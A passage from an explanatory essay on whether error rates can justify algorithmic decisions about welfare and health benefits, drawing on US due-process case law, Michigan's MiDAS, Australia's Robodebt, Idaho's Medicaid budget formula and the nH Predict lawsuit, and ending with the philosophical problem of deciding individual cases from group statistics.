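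These figures don't measure how often the agency made mistakes. Some people with good cases never appeal, perhaps because they are ill or doubt they can win. Others win on evidence the agency never had, since claimants could add to their files at any time and 30–40% of appeals involved new medical examinations. The Court treated the rates as relevant but not decisive, remarking that "bare statistics rarely provide a satisfactory measure" of a procedure's fairness.

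Deployers of AI and their critics disagree in the same way. A company that says people successfully appeal only 1% of its decisions is quoting a figure like the government's 3.3%. A critic who says that most appeals succeed is quoting a figure like the 58.6%. Measuring how often the first decisions were wrong requires checking a random sample of them, including ones that nobody appealed.

### What each claimant still received

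The Court did not treat a low reversal rate as a substitute for procedure. Before stopping Eldridge's benefits, the agency had to tell him its tentative decision, give its reasons, summarise the evidence and let him answer in writing. His representative could see the whole file, but Eldridge himself could not read his medical reports, a rule the Court called a "curious limitation". Afterwards he could ask for reconsideration, a hearing before an administrative law judge, and then review by a court. If he won, he would receive the payments he had missed.

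The Court relied on each of these steps. It repeated that an agency must give a person some kind of hearing before finally taking away a property interest such as benefits, and it described the essence of due process as notice of the case against a person and an "opportunity to meet it". The average risk of error therefore affected how elaborate the hearing had to be and whether it came before or after the payments stopped, but not whether Eldridge got one.

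The arithmetic alone would not guarantee people a chance to reply. If only five of the 6,800 flags were wrong, letting people reply would still cost $136,000 but would spare families at most $2,500. Under the formula, the agency could stop the payments without hearing from anyone. The Court's statements about notice and an opportunity to respond suggest that it could not, at least if the claimant never got a chance to reply. An agency with an extremely accurate system might persuade a court that people can reply after their payments stop, but it would still have to give them that chance.

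### Can an accurate algorithm provide due process?

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that machine learning can satisfy the test in Eldridge's case. An agency can measure an algorithm's errors on test data before relying on it. If the algorithm makes fewer mistakes than officials do and costs less, it does well on both the risk of error and the government's interest, and the claimant's interest is the same whoever decides. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), they add that agencies can generally meet their duty to explain themselves by disclosing an algorithm's purpose, how it works in broad terms and how well it performs.

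The Eldridge opinion supports counting errors across the system. The Court called a trial-like hearing "neither a required, nor even the most effective, method" of deciding every question, and gave weight to administrators' good-faith judgement about their own procedures. Officials also make mistakes, and nobody can directly observe how an official weighed the evidence. If software decides more claims correctly than officials do, a rule that kept officials in place would harm the people whose claims they get wrong.

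But a test on past cases may show only how often the algorithm agrees with past officials, as with the New Zealand tool that flagged injury claims. Even a better measure of accuracy would settle only part of the question about risk, because the Court also asked how much an additional safeguard would help. That depends on what information the claimant has that the system lacks. The Northern Ireland families whom HMRC flagged could have explained in one telephone call that they had flown home through Dublin. Testing the travel data against itself would not have shown how useful that call would be.

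A general account of the algorithm also helps a claimant less than the letter Eldridge received. He could dispute the finding about his back because the agency told him about it. A claimant who learns only that a 95% accurate model gave her a high risk score has nothing specific to dispute. An agency can avoid this problem, even with a model that nobody fully understands, by using the score only to choose files for review and then giving the claimant an official's reasons and the records behind them.

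In *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974), the law professor Jerry Mashaw argued that hearings are a poor way to keep a mass benefits programme accurate, because they help only the people who appeal, and nobody appeals against a payment they should not have received. He wanted due process to include quality control, with the agency checking its own decisions, looking for patterns of error and correcting their causes.

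In the worked example, suppose one in ten of the wrongly flagged claimants appeals and they all win. The agency corrects 490 decisions and leaves 4,410 wrong. Reviewers who checked a random sample of 400 flagged claims would find about 288 mistakes, and could estimate the error rate among flagged claims to within about five percentage points. They would see at once that the system should not stop payments by itself, which the agency might never learn from appeals.

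Quality control based on random samples can easily miss a fault that affects a small group, as HMRC's pilot did. It also doesn't help claimants outside the sample until the agency acts on the findings. Appeals and sampling catch different mistakes, so an agency needs both.

In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication in Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), Mashaw argued that the Court's test concentrated on accuracy and cost and neglected other reasons for fair procedure, such as dignity and equality. If an agency correctly stops a woman's benefits without telling her why, she can still complain that she lost her income without anyone listening to her, and a better accuracy rate would not address that complaint.

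### What a general rule may settle

Agencies do not have to decide every fact afresh for each person. Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with a bad back and high blood pressure, applied for disability benefits in 1979. Her claim depended on whether someone with her health, age, education and experience could do other jobs that existed in significant numbers in the national economy. Officials used to call vocational experts to answer this question at each hearing, and similar claimants could get different answers. In 1978 the government replaced much of this testimony with a published table. An official determined the claimant's strength, age, education and work experience, then looked up the result in the table.

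In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed the government to use a table to decide whether there were jobs a disability claimant could do. The law required an individualized determination, and Campbell had received one about her own abilities. The number of jobs in the country does not vary by claimant, so the government could settle that question once, by a general rule. Claimants could also argue that the table did not fit their circumstances.

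In *Stanley v. Illinois* (1972), the Supreme Court considered a state law that made children of unmarried parents wards of the state when their mother died, without requiring proof that the father was unfit. Peter Stanley had lived on and off with his children's mother for 18 years, and the state took the children when she died. Illinois argued that most unmarried fathers are unsuitable parents. The Court accepted that this might be true but still held that Stanley was entitled to a hearing on his own fitness. "Procedure by presumption is always cheaper and easier than individualized determination," Justice Byron White wrote, but it disregarded what mattered in Stanley's case.

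Chief Justice Warren Burger argued in dissent that the state could rely on common experience of how unmarried fathers behave. White's answer holds even if that experience is accurate. If most unmarried fathers were indifferent, few would ask for a hearing, so offering one would cost little. The same reasoning applies to an accurate AI system. If nearly all its decisions are right, and people who know their claims were rightly denied seldom appeal, the agency can afford to hear those who do.

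Stanley's case does not forbid every blunt rule. In *Weinberger v. Salfi* (1975) the Court upheld a law that denied certain survivors' benefits to widows married for less than nine months. Congress wanted to discourage sham marriages to dying workers, but the rule also excluded some genuine marriages. A hearing would not have helped Mrs Salfi, because she did not meet the condition. Congress may define eligibility for a benefit crudely, especially when money is at stake rather than the custody of children.

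An agency's algorithm usually estimates whether a particular person meets conditions that the legislature has already set, rather than changing who qualifies. The table in Campbell's case applied a general fact to findings about her. A model that predicts from other people's records that she is probably fit for work would replace those findings, which would be closer to what Illinois did.

### Duties about systems

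Some statutes contain their own percentages. In return for federal welfare money, Arizona had to run a programme that found absent parents and collected child support from them. The state's auditor reported that the programme obtained regular payments for fewer than 5% of the parents it served. Five mothers sued under section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue state officials who violate their federal rights. They asked a court to order Arizona to achieve "substantial compliance" with the federal requirements.

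Under the federal standard for substantial compliance, a state had to provide most of the required services in 75% of the cases that auditors reviewed and meet the rules on opening and closing cases in 90%. In the Supreme Court's *Blessing v. Freestone* (1997), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor called the standard a "yardstick" for the federal government to measure the whole system's performance. A state could meet it even if a particular mother was "among the 10 or 25 percent of persons whose needs ultimately go unmet". If a state fell short, the government could audit it more often and cut its welfare grant by up to 5%, but no parent had an individual right to have the state meet the standard.

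The mothers' demand for substantial compliance was the wrong claim because it concerned the programme as a whole, not what it owed each of them. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a judge to determine whether they had more specific claims. One mother said that the state had collected money from her former husband but failed to pass on the first $50 of each payment. A federal statute might well have entitled her to that money, regardless of how many other parents had received theirs.

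The phrase "aggregate focus" comes from a case about a student's privacy. A staff member at Gonzaga University in Washington State overheard a rumour that a student had committed sexual misconduct. She discussed it with the state's teacher-certification agency and named him. He learned of this only when he heard that he would not get the character reference he needed to become a teacher. A jury awarded him $450,000 for the breach of a federal law on education records, along with damages on other claims.

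In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that a former student could not sue under section 1983 over the release of his records in breach of the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act. The Act told the Secretary of Education not to fund institutions with a "policy or practice" of releasing records without consent, so it was concerned with how an institution generally behaved, not with individual disclosures. The Court contrasted it with civil rights laws under which "no person" may suffer discrimination. The Court also held that people can use section 1983 to enforce a federal statute only if Congress has unambiguously given them a right.

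A university that leaked one student's file in ten years could truthfully tell the Secretary that it had no practice of leaking files. That would be a complete answer under this law, but it wouldn't answer a student suing over his own file under a state privacy law. Similarly, an AI deployer's error rate can settle a regulator's question about the system and leave open whether the deployer has wronged the complainant.

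### Late decisions

Neither of those cases decided whether an agency can use its overall record as a defence when a rule does entitle each person to something. Lower courts have faced that question over deadlines. Federal rules required states to decide appeals about Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a family welfare programme, within 90 days. Claimants in New Jersey whose appeals had taken 94 to 111 days sued. During the case, the state raised the share of appeals it decided on time from 83% to 96%, or 400 out of 417.

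In *Shands v. Tull* (1979), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that substantial compliance was enough. It noted that Congress allowed the government to withdraw funding only if a state failed "substantially" to comply, and that states with low error rates could earn bonuses. The judges inferred from this that Congress meant to make some allowance for the difficulty of running a large bureaucracy. They also relied on a letter in which the federal department described its task as ensuring substantial compliance.

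New Jersey finished 96% of appeals on time, but only 76% of those in which it changed its original decision in the claimant's favor. The 17 late cases in this group were the only late cases in the period. On these figures, about 71 people won their appeals, and the state decided all of the roughly 346 other appeals on time. Twelve of the 17 people whose decisions were late did not keep their full benefits while they waited. The delays were a few weeks at most for the claimants named in the lawsuit, but the overall rate was a poor measure of how promptly the state served the people the deadline was most meant to protect.

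The trial judge had also ordered New Jersey to pay claimants their benefits whenever an appeal ran past 90 days, which would have allowed some delay at the state's expense. The Third Circuit cancelled this order along with the injunction, but said the claimants could return to court if the state's performance deteriorated.

Armen Merjian, a lawyer for an organisation that serves people with HIV and AIDS, attacked the ruling in *Substantial Compliance Permits Substantial Suffering* (Merjian, 2002). He points out that the funding rule governs relations between Washington and the states, and that withdrawing money from a whole programme is a drastic penalty. It makes sense to reserve that penalty for serious failures, but this does not mean that an individual claimant has to accept a late decision. He adds that the standard counted how many cases were late but not how long they took, so a state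 within its percentage could make the applicants in those late cases wait for months or years. One applicant with AIDS waited six months for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He spent at least $832 of his own money and volunteered for experimental drug trials to get medicine.

By 2002 four other federal appeals courts had required full compliance with such deadlines. One was the Ninth Circuit, in *Withrow v. Concannon* (1991), where claimants sued Oregon over late hearings in the welfare, Medicaid and food stamp programmes. The trial judge had ruled for the state because it had substantially complied. The appeals court reversed, holding that the claimants were entitled to "compliance, not 'substantial compliance'". Judge William Canby wrote that it was "no comfort" to somebody whose hearing was late that the state was mostly on time.

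The appeals court also corrected how Oregon's rate was calculated. The trial judge had left out disputes over alleged overpayments, although the federal deadlines covered them, and a person waiting for such a decision does not know whether she is in debt. But the appeals court let Oregon count cases that claimants settled or dropped before a hearing, because otherwise the state would have had less reason to settle.

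Judge Stephen Trott, dissenting, thought the majority had reasoned wrongly "from the unit to the aggregate". In his view, Congress might expect a decision in each case within 90 days without expecting a bureaucracy to meet that deadline every time, and he doubted that any bureaucracy ever had. If Congress was willing to fund a state that complied substantially, he saw no reason for judges to demand more, at a time when states were cutting other services. A claimant whose decision was late could ask an Oregon court to order the agency to decide. The claimants disputed how well that remedy worked, and the majority expressed no opinion.

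Trott was right that a broken promise to one person does not prove that the system is badly run, and the majority largely accepted this when it came to remedies. It said that a court need not issue an injunction, an order to obey the rules, over one or a few isolated delays. A court that did issue one should not punish officials for every inadvertent lapse, provided they were complying "as strictly as is humanly possible". But each claimant was still entitled to a decision on time, and a state could not defeat a claim merely by showing that it usually met the deadline.

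This division makes sense for AI too. No court can order a system never to make a mistake, and a very low error rate is a good reason not to order the deployer to rebuild it, but a poor reason to deny that the claimant was entitled to a correct decision or to refuse to correct the one she received.

### One rule with both kinds of duty

The rules on unemployment benefits avoid much of this argument by stating the two duties separately. The Employment and Training Administration's *Standard for Appeals Promptness* (1972) requires state laws to provide for deciding appeals with the greatest promptness that is administratively feasible. What is feasible depends on the facts of each case, so a complex dispute, or one in which a claimant asks for a postponement, may reasonably take longer than a simple one.

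The federal government checks each state's performance by percentages. Under federal regulations in the eCFR, a state complies substantially if it decides at least 60% of first appeals within 30 days and at least 80% within 45.

Suppose a state decides 1,000 appeals, 650 of them within 30 days and 850 within 45, which is enough to pass the federal check. Among the 150 slower cases, one took 80 days because a witness was in hospital, and another took 80 days because a clerk lost the file. The state has probably treated the first claimant properly, but it has failed the second, even though it passed the check and both claimants waited equally long. The percentages were not designed to distinguish between these two cases and cannot do so.

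The percentages are still useful, because a single claimant cannot tell whether her delay was bad luck or part of a pattern, and a federal official cannot investigate every file. A rule for benefits algorithms could copy this arrangement. It might require the agency to keep wrongful suspensions below a set share, measured by auditors, and to give each claimant reasons, a reply and a prompt correction even when it meets that target.

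### Who can enforce the duty after *Medina*

Even a duty owed to each person may be hard for that person to enforce. In 2018 South Carolina's governor excluded abortion clinics from Medicaid. Federal law requires states to let Medicaid patients use any qualified provider, and one patient, Julie Edwards, wanted to go to Planned Parenthood for gynaecological care. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* that she could not sue under section 1983 to enforce that requirement.

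The Congressional Research Service's *High Court Rejects Private Challenges to Medicaid Provider Requirements* (2025) explains that the Court told judges to stop relying on the fairly loose test from *Blessing*, which asked whether Congress meant to benefit the plaintiff, whether her interest was too vague for a court to enforce, and whether the duty was mandatory. A law that attaches conditions to federal money must now use clear rights-creating terms and focus unmistakably on individuals. The model is a set of nursing home rules that expressly give residents rights, such as freedom from restraints used as punishment or for the staff's convenience.

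Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, thought the Medicaid provision easily met this standard, since it refers to individuals eligible for assistance and sets out what states must do for them. The student at Gonzaga lost because Congress had written about institutions. Edwards lost although the provision mentioned people like her, because the majority read it as a condition of the state's funding. Enforcement now rests mainly with the federal health department, which can withhold money from a state that is not in "substantial" compliance. A patient protected by a federal rule may therefore still depend on an official who looks at the state's overall record.

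The ruling also weakens the cases about late decisions. Oregon never argued that its claimants had no right to sue over the federal deadlines. A state in its position today almost certainly would, and a claimant would then have to show that Congress had unmistakably given her a right to a timely decision. If she failed, the appeals courts' requirement of full compliance would help her little in practice, although she might still have a remedy under state law.

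*Medina* concerned statutory rights, but section 1983 also covers constitutional rights. A claimant whose state benefits stop without notice or a chance to reply can still sue for a breach of due process, as several people have done after losing benefits because of an algorithm. She has to show only that the agency did not give her the procedure it owed her, not that its system makes many mistakes.

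## What happened when algorithms decided benefits?

In late 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could accuse people of fraud and fine them without any official looking at the case. By mid-2015 it had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state later reviewed some of them and found that the system had been wrong in 93% of the cases it reviewed, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

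The agency had reasons to want tighter checks. The recession had pushed Michigan's unemployment rate to 15.3%, and by 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024). The state's auditor had also found that the agency had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). MiDAS compared people's claims with information from employers. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant an online questionnaire, often through an account that people who had returned to work had no reason to check. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, the system made a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back, with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. MiDAS created some of the discrepancies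 itself by spreading a person's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March seemed to have had a job while claiming.

A 93% error rate among flagged cases means a predictive value of about 7%, compared with 28% for the imaginary benefits agency whose system was 95% accurate. The errors counted here are wrong findings of fraud, not necessarily wrong findings of overpayment. In the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an update on its review, the agency said that only 5% of the reversals were made because there had been no overpayment. Many of the other people may have received too much money through an honest mistake, their own or an employer's, and a mismatch between two records could not show who had lied.

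Grant Bauserman and two other claimants sued the agency on behalf of everyone in their position. Section 1983 does not let people claim damages from a state agency, so they relied on the due process clause of Michigan's constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that the case could go ahead. The Institute for Justice's *Michigan* summarises the ruling as allowing damages for a breach of the state constitution unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government, or another branch has provided an adequate remedy. About 40,000 workers could then sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). Michigan settled three months later for $20 million.

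The constitutional claim was about missing procedure and did not depend on MiDAS's 93% error rate, though that rate made the lawsuit much larger. If MiDAS had instead been right 93% of the time, it would still have wrongly accused about 3,750 of the 53,633 people, and each of them could have complained that the agency took their money without properly telling them why or hearing their answer. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that a state audit had already concluded the agency needed to explain its accusations better.

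### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a similar shortcut with people's earnings. It began in 2015 and was meant to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

A person's welfare payment depended on her earnings each fortnight, but the government checked it against tax records of her yearly income. If the tax figure looked too high, the government wrote to ask her for an explanation, sometimes years later. If she did not reply, or could no longer find her payslips, the software treated her as having earned the same amount every fortnight. It calculated her "debt" from the difference between this averaged income and what she had reported while receiving payments, as ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* explains.

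Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A student and a shop worker each claim it for 13 fortnights, half the year, and report no earnings for that period. The student is telling the truth, because she worked only in the other half of the year, but the shop worker had a steady job throughout.

| | Student | Shop worker |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while claiming | $0 | $1,000 |
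| Earnings per fortnight in the rest of the year | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Income for the year | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Average per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Debt according to averaging | $5,850 | $5,850 |
| True debt | $0 | $5,850 |

At $1,000 a fortnight, each would have been entitled to only $50, so the software would bill each of them $450 for each of the 13 fortnights. The bill would be correct for the shop worker but not for the student. No improvement to the software could distinguish the two cases, because their tax records are identical. Somebody would have to look at a payslip or a bank statement.

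Income averaging would be harmless if nearly everyone on welfare had steady earnings, but people without standard full-time hours were unlikely to, as Peter Whiteford, who analysed robodebt for the Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Students were especially at risk because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

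In early 2017 the government acknowledged that about one in five people who got a letter turned out to owe nothing. It did not count these letters as errors, because they only asked for information. But a person who could not answer a letter received a debt, and the one-in-five figure could not show how many of those debts were false.

Several tribunal decisions rejected the use of averaging, yet the scheme continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each ruling helped the person who appealed but left the method in place. In November 2019, the government conceded in Deanna Amato's Federal Court case that it had lacked the evidence to decide she owed the money. By then the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage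 Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

Commissioner Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023. In her preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". She also wrote, in a passage included in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, that the scheme had left people "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". She objected mainly to the lack of individual inquiry. Some of the 400,000 people had probably been overpaid, but the government had not found out which.

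The government refunded what it had collected and cancelled the remaining debts. It settled a class action in 2021 for a further A$112 million, and in September 2025 agreed to add A$475 million, subject to court approval. SBS reported that Holmes had thought a compensation scheme would be too complex and had suggested raising welfare payments instead. Higher payments would not have helped victims who had since left welfare, and would have gone to many people the debt scheme had never affected.

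### Idaho's budgets

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. Each year the state sets a spending limit for each person. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, many participants received notices in 2011 that their budgets had gone down, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, and the participants sued.

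The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the formula worked. An assessor visited the participant, scored her needs on a form and typed the answers into a program, which began with a fixed sum and adjusted it after each answer. For one participant, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation.

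The state had tried to build this program from the records of 3,512 people. It discarded about 1,300 records that were plainly wrong, and others had unmatched identity numbers, missing assessments or impossible amounts, including one budget of $24 million. That left 733 usable records, about a fifth of the original number, and one region was substantially underrepresented. The state argued that the sample was still statistically adequate. Chief Judge B. Lynn Winmill replied that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too.

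The state's own officials estimated that the program gave too little money to between 10% and 15% of its roughly 3,600 participants, or about 360 to 540 people. Lawyers for the state responded that the average participant spent less than her budget allowed. "But averages do not negate specifics," Winmill wrote. If 3,100 people have more than they need and 500 cannot pay for enough care, the average budget may look generous, but the surplus does not go to the 500.

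Winmill also used the results of appeals. The state used to let an official reconsider a budget, and 62% of the reconsidered budgets went up. That rate can't be applied to all budgets, because people with adequate budgets had little reason to ask. If 500 people had asked, 310 would have received more money, which is only 9% of participants and fits the officials' estimate quite well. He treated the 62% as a reason to doubt the program and to look closely at how the state corrected its mistakes, not as the program's error rate.

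The state made errors hard to correct. It had abolished reconsideration, and a participant now had to show that she needed a higher budget for her "health and safety", a phrase that no rule defined. If the first reviewer refused, the state gave no reasons. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and the state did not pay anyone specifically to help with appeals. It also barred participants from using the scoring booklet as evidence at a hearing because a publisher owned the copyright, so a participant who knew that the assessor had misjudged her might have no way to prove it.

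Winmill applied the test from Eldridge's case and held that the program's unreliability and the weak appeal process both violated due process. He gave the state 90 days to produce plans for defining "health and safety", finding every participant a competent helper, letting participants use the booklet, and improving and regularly testing the program. So he objected to the error rate, the missing explanations and the lack of a proper inquiry into individual cases, but he added that he was "not requiring perfection". A known error rate did not in itself make the formula unlawful, but it meant that the state had to test the formula and provide an appeal that worked.

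### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older people, and private insurers run a version of it called Medicare Advantage. Several patients and their families are suing the largest insurer, UnitedHealth, over a program called nH Predict. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the program compared a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million patients to predict how long the patient would need care after leaving hospital. It also alleges that UnitedHealth told staff to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the prediction and punished those who deviated.

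Glennette Kell, one of the patients, injured her knee and an artery in a fall in August 2023. Surgeons immobilised her leg with a metal frame, and her doctor referred her for about three months of care. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth ended her coverage after about two weeks. An independent reviewer ruled in her favour, but a second denial had arrived the day before. When she appealed again, the reviewer sided with the insurer, and she paid about $10,000 herself.

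The patients claim that the model has a 90% error rate, which newspapers and websites have often repeated. The figure is their estimate of the share of denials reversed on appeal, and they make the claim "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they expect to prove but do not yet know. The American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No* points out that reversals on appeal do not correspond directly to the tool's mistakes. As in Idaho, the people who appeal are not typical, and an appeal tests the insurer's decision, not the model's prediction. Kell's case would add both reversed and upheld denials to the count.

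The patients also allege that only about 0.2% of people appeal, but that figure is for Affordable Care Act plans, not Medicare Advantage. The health research group KFF found that Medicare Advantage patients appealed 11.7% of refused requests for advance approval in 2023 and won 81.7% of those appeals. At those rates, patients would appeal 117 of every 1,000 refusals and overturn about 96. A critic could quote the 82% of appeals that succeeded and an insurer the 10% of all refusals that were overturned, just as the two sides in Eldridge quoted different reversal rates.

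UnitedHealth denies the allegation. Its lawyers say in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that the 90% appears to relate to the whole market. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the process differently. According to the memorandum, nurses and therapists called care coordinators use nH Predict to plan care. They may approve coverage but not refuse it, and a doctor individually reviews any case that might end in refusal.

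In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two continue. UnitedHealth's insurance documents state that its clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) allows the patients to argue that the company broke this promise by letting software decide. The judge also excused the patients from finishing the official appeals process, which was practically impossible if, as they alleged, UnitedHealth sent a new denial after every successful appeal and paid the few claims that got near the final stage.

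If UnitedHealth promised a doctor's decision and patients got a computer's, it therefore broke the contract even if nH Predict was usually right. Accuracy could still affect the damages, because a patient whom any doctor would have refused may have lost little. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a broad range of documents, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. By late September no court had decided whether the allegations were true, according to Potter's (2026) *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

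### Rules against deciding from group data

Since January 2024 a federal rule, 42 CFR 422.101(c), has required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's own circumstances, including her medical history, her doctors' recommendations and her clinical notes. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, explained how the rule applies to algorithms. An insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end her care because of the prediction alone. It must first reassess her and find that she no longer needs that level of care. An insurer breaks the rule if its algorithm decides coverage from a larger data set instead of the patient's own records.

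The rule has no exception for accurate models. Suppose an algorithm predicts that patients like Kell will be ready to go home after 14 days, and 95% of them are. The insurer must still examine each one on the fourteenth day. This is sensible, because by then the most useful evidence is the patient's current condition. It is easy to check whether she can walk, and a prediction made two weeks earlier could not have included that.

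California adopted a similar rule for health insurers in its Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), which took effect in January 2025. An insurer's software may not base a decision solely on a group data set and must consider the patient's own clinical history and circumstances. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Insurers must also review the software periodically to improve its accuracy. Like the rules on unemployment appeals, the Act imposes duties both for the system as a whole and for each individual case.

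Other states followed. A Maryland law in force since October 2025 also stops insurers from relying solely on group data. A 2025 Texas law forbids using automated systems to decide refusals, even in part. Nebraska's law, in force since January 2026, prohibits refusing care as medically unnecessary solely on the basis of AI. Arizona has required a medical director to review such refusals personally since July 2026. These state laws would not help Kell, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. They also mostly don't apply to employers that pay for their workers' care themselves.

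A doctor's signature does not guarantee that the doctor considered the individual case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of about 300,000 refusals, which Cigna disputed. Pappas (2025), a letter to the judge from UnitedHealth's lawyer, quotes a federal rule that already required the company to have a doctor or similar professional review refusals. The better rules specify what the reviewer must consider as well as who must sign. A regulator can check whether reviewers comply by timing reviews and by sampling files to see whether the reasons mention anything specific to the patient.

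### Caseworkers make mistakes too

Officials were making mistakes long before these systems existed, as defenders of automation can fairly point out. In 2011, before MiDAS, Michigan's auditor estimated that errors at the unemployment agency had cost taxpayers $260 million (Pluta, 2011). The errors included thousands of overpayments that the agency had never recovered. In Idaho, assessors copied scores by hand from a long booklet onto worksheets and added them up, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

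When Michigan finished its review in August 2017, it had reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which staff took some part. The findings involving staff were wrong far less often, but a process that wrongly accuses people of fraud 44% of the time is still dreadful. These officials were working within a badly designed system, so the 44% figure is not a fair measure of what careful caseworkers could do, though it does show that adding a person to the process is not enough.

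An algorithm's errors can also be easier to fix than caseworkers' errors. Suppose that 100 caseworkers decide 1,000 claims each and get 8% wrong, for various reasons. An algorithm also gets 8,000 of those 100,000 claims wrong, but 5,000 of the errors come from one fault in how it reads irregular pay. The agency can fix that fault once and spare about 5,000 people the next year. To do as well with its caseworkers, it would have to find and retrain most of them, and start again when they left. This is a good reason to prefer the algorithm even if the two are equally accurate today.

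But the agency has to look for the fault and be willing to fix it. Idaho knew its formula needed recalculating every year and had not done it. A manager testified that lawyers had advised the state to stop testing during the lawsuit. The Australian government continued using averaging for years despite rulings against it. Until somebody stops it, a bad formula reaches everyone it applies to, not just one caseload as a caseworker's bad habit would.

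Robodebt also needed more than a software correction, because annual tax figures don't show how much someone earned in each fortnight. Better data might have shown this. Australian employers now report wages to the tax office every payday, and a system that matched those reports to the right fortnights would make far fewer mistakes about students. It would still need a way for people to dispute an amount their employer had reported incorrectly.

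Correcting the algorithm helps only future claimants unless the agency also reopens past cases. Michigan reviewed its fraud findings, and by May 2017 it had found that it owed refunds in 13% of the cases it had reversed and had paid out $722,093.

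## Can a rate found in a group decide one person's case?

Robodebt's averaging was a poor guide to what one student had earned, so it is easy to say why the government should not have relied on it. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about a harder case, in which the group's rate is accurate and nobody has better evidence. The question then is whether the rate can prove what one person did or what happened to her.

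### The gatecrashers and the blue bus

The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described the problem in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A rodeo has 1,000 people in its seats, but only 499 paid, so 501 got in without paying. The organisers issued no tickets and cannot tell who paid. They sue one spectator for the entrance fee. The chance that he didn't pay is 50.1%, and a civil court normally asks only whether a fact is more likely than not. Yet hardly anyone thinks the organisers should win. If they could win against him, they could win against all 1,000 and collect a second fee from the 499 who had already paid.

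This would seem wrong even if the margin were wider. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 got in without paying. A court that ruled against every spectator would make 100 mistakes, compared with 900 if it ruled for every spectator. Most people still feel uneasy about making any one of them pay on this evidence.

The same difficulty arose in *Smith v. Rapid Transit, Inc.* (1945). A bus forced a woman's car off the road at night in Winthrop, Massachusetts, and she could not say whose bus it was. Only one company had a licence to run a route along that street, but the state's highest court held that this was not enough evidence against the company, because another bus could have been there. *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), by the law professor Laurence Tribe, turned the case into a puzzle in which a blue bus injures somebody and one company owns 80% of the town's blue buses. A jury could find against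 the company if an eyewitness who is right 80% of the time had seen its name on the bus. The company's share of the buses is also 80%, but most lawyers think that share alone would not be enough.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that the witness's testimony differs from the company's share of the buses because it is causally linked to the accident. If the witness is right, she names the company because she saw its bus there. The company's share would have been the same whichever bus caused the accident, so a verdict based on it could be correct only by luck.

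Thomson's account can accommodate DNA evidence, even though experts state the strength of a match as a population statistic. The culprit left the DNA at the scene, so a true match has the right kind of cause, and the jury can use the statistic to judge how likely a coincidental match is. A tougher objection is that a court following her advice will get more cases wrong, so a defender of her account has to explain why a causal link is worth the extra errors.

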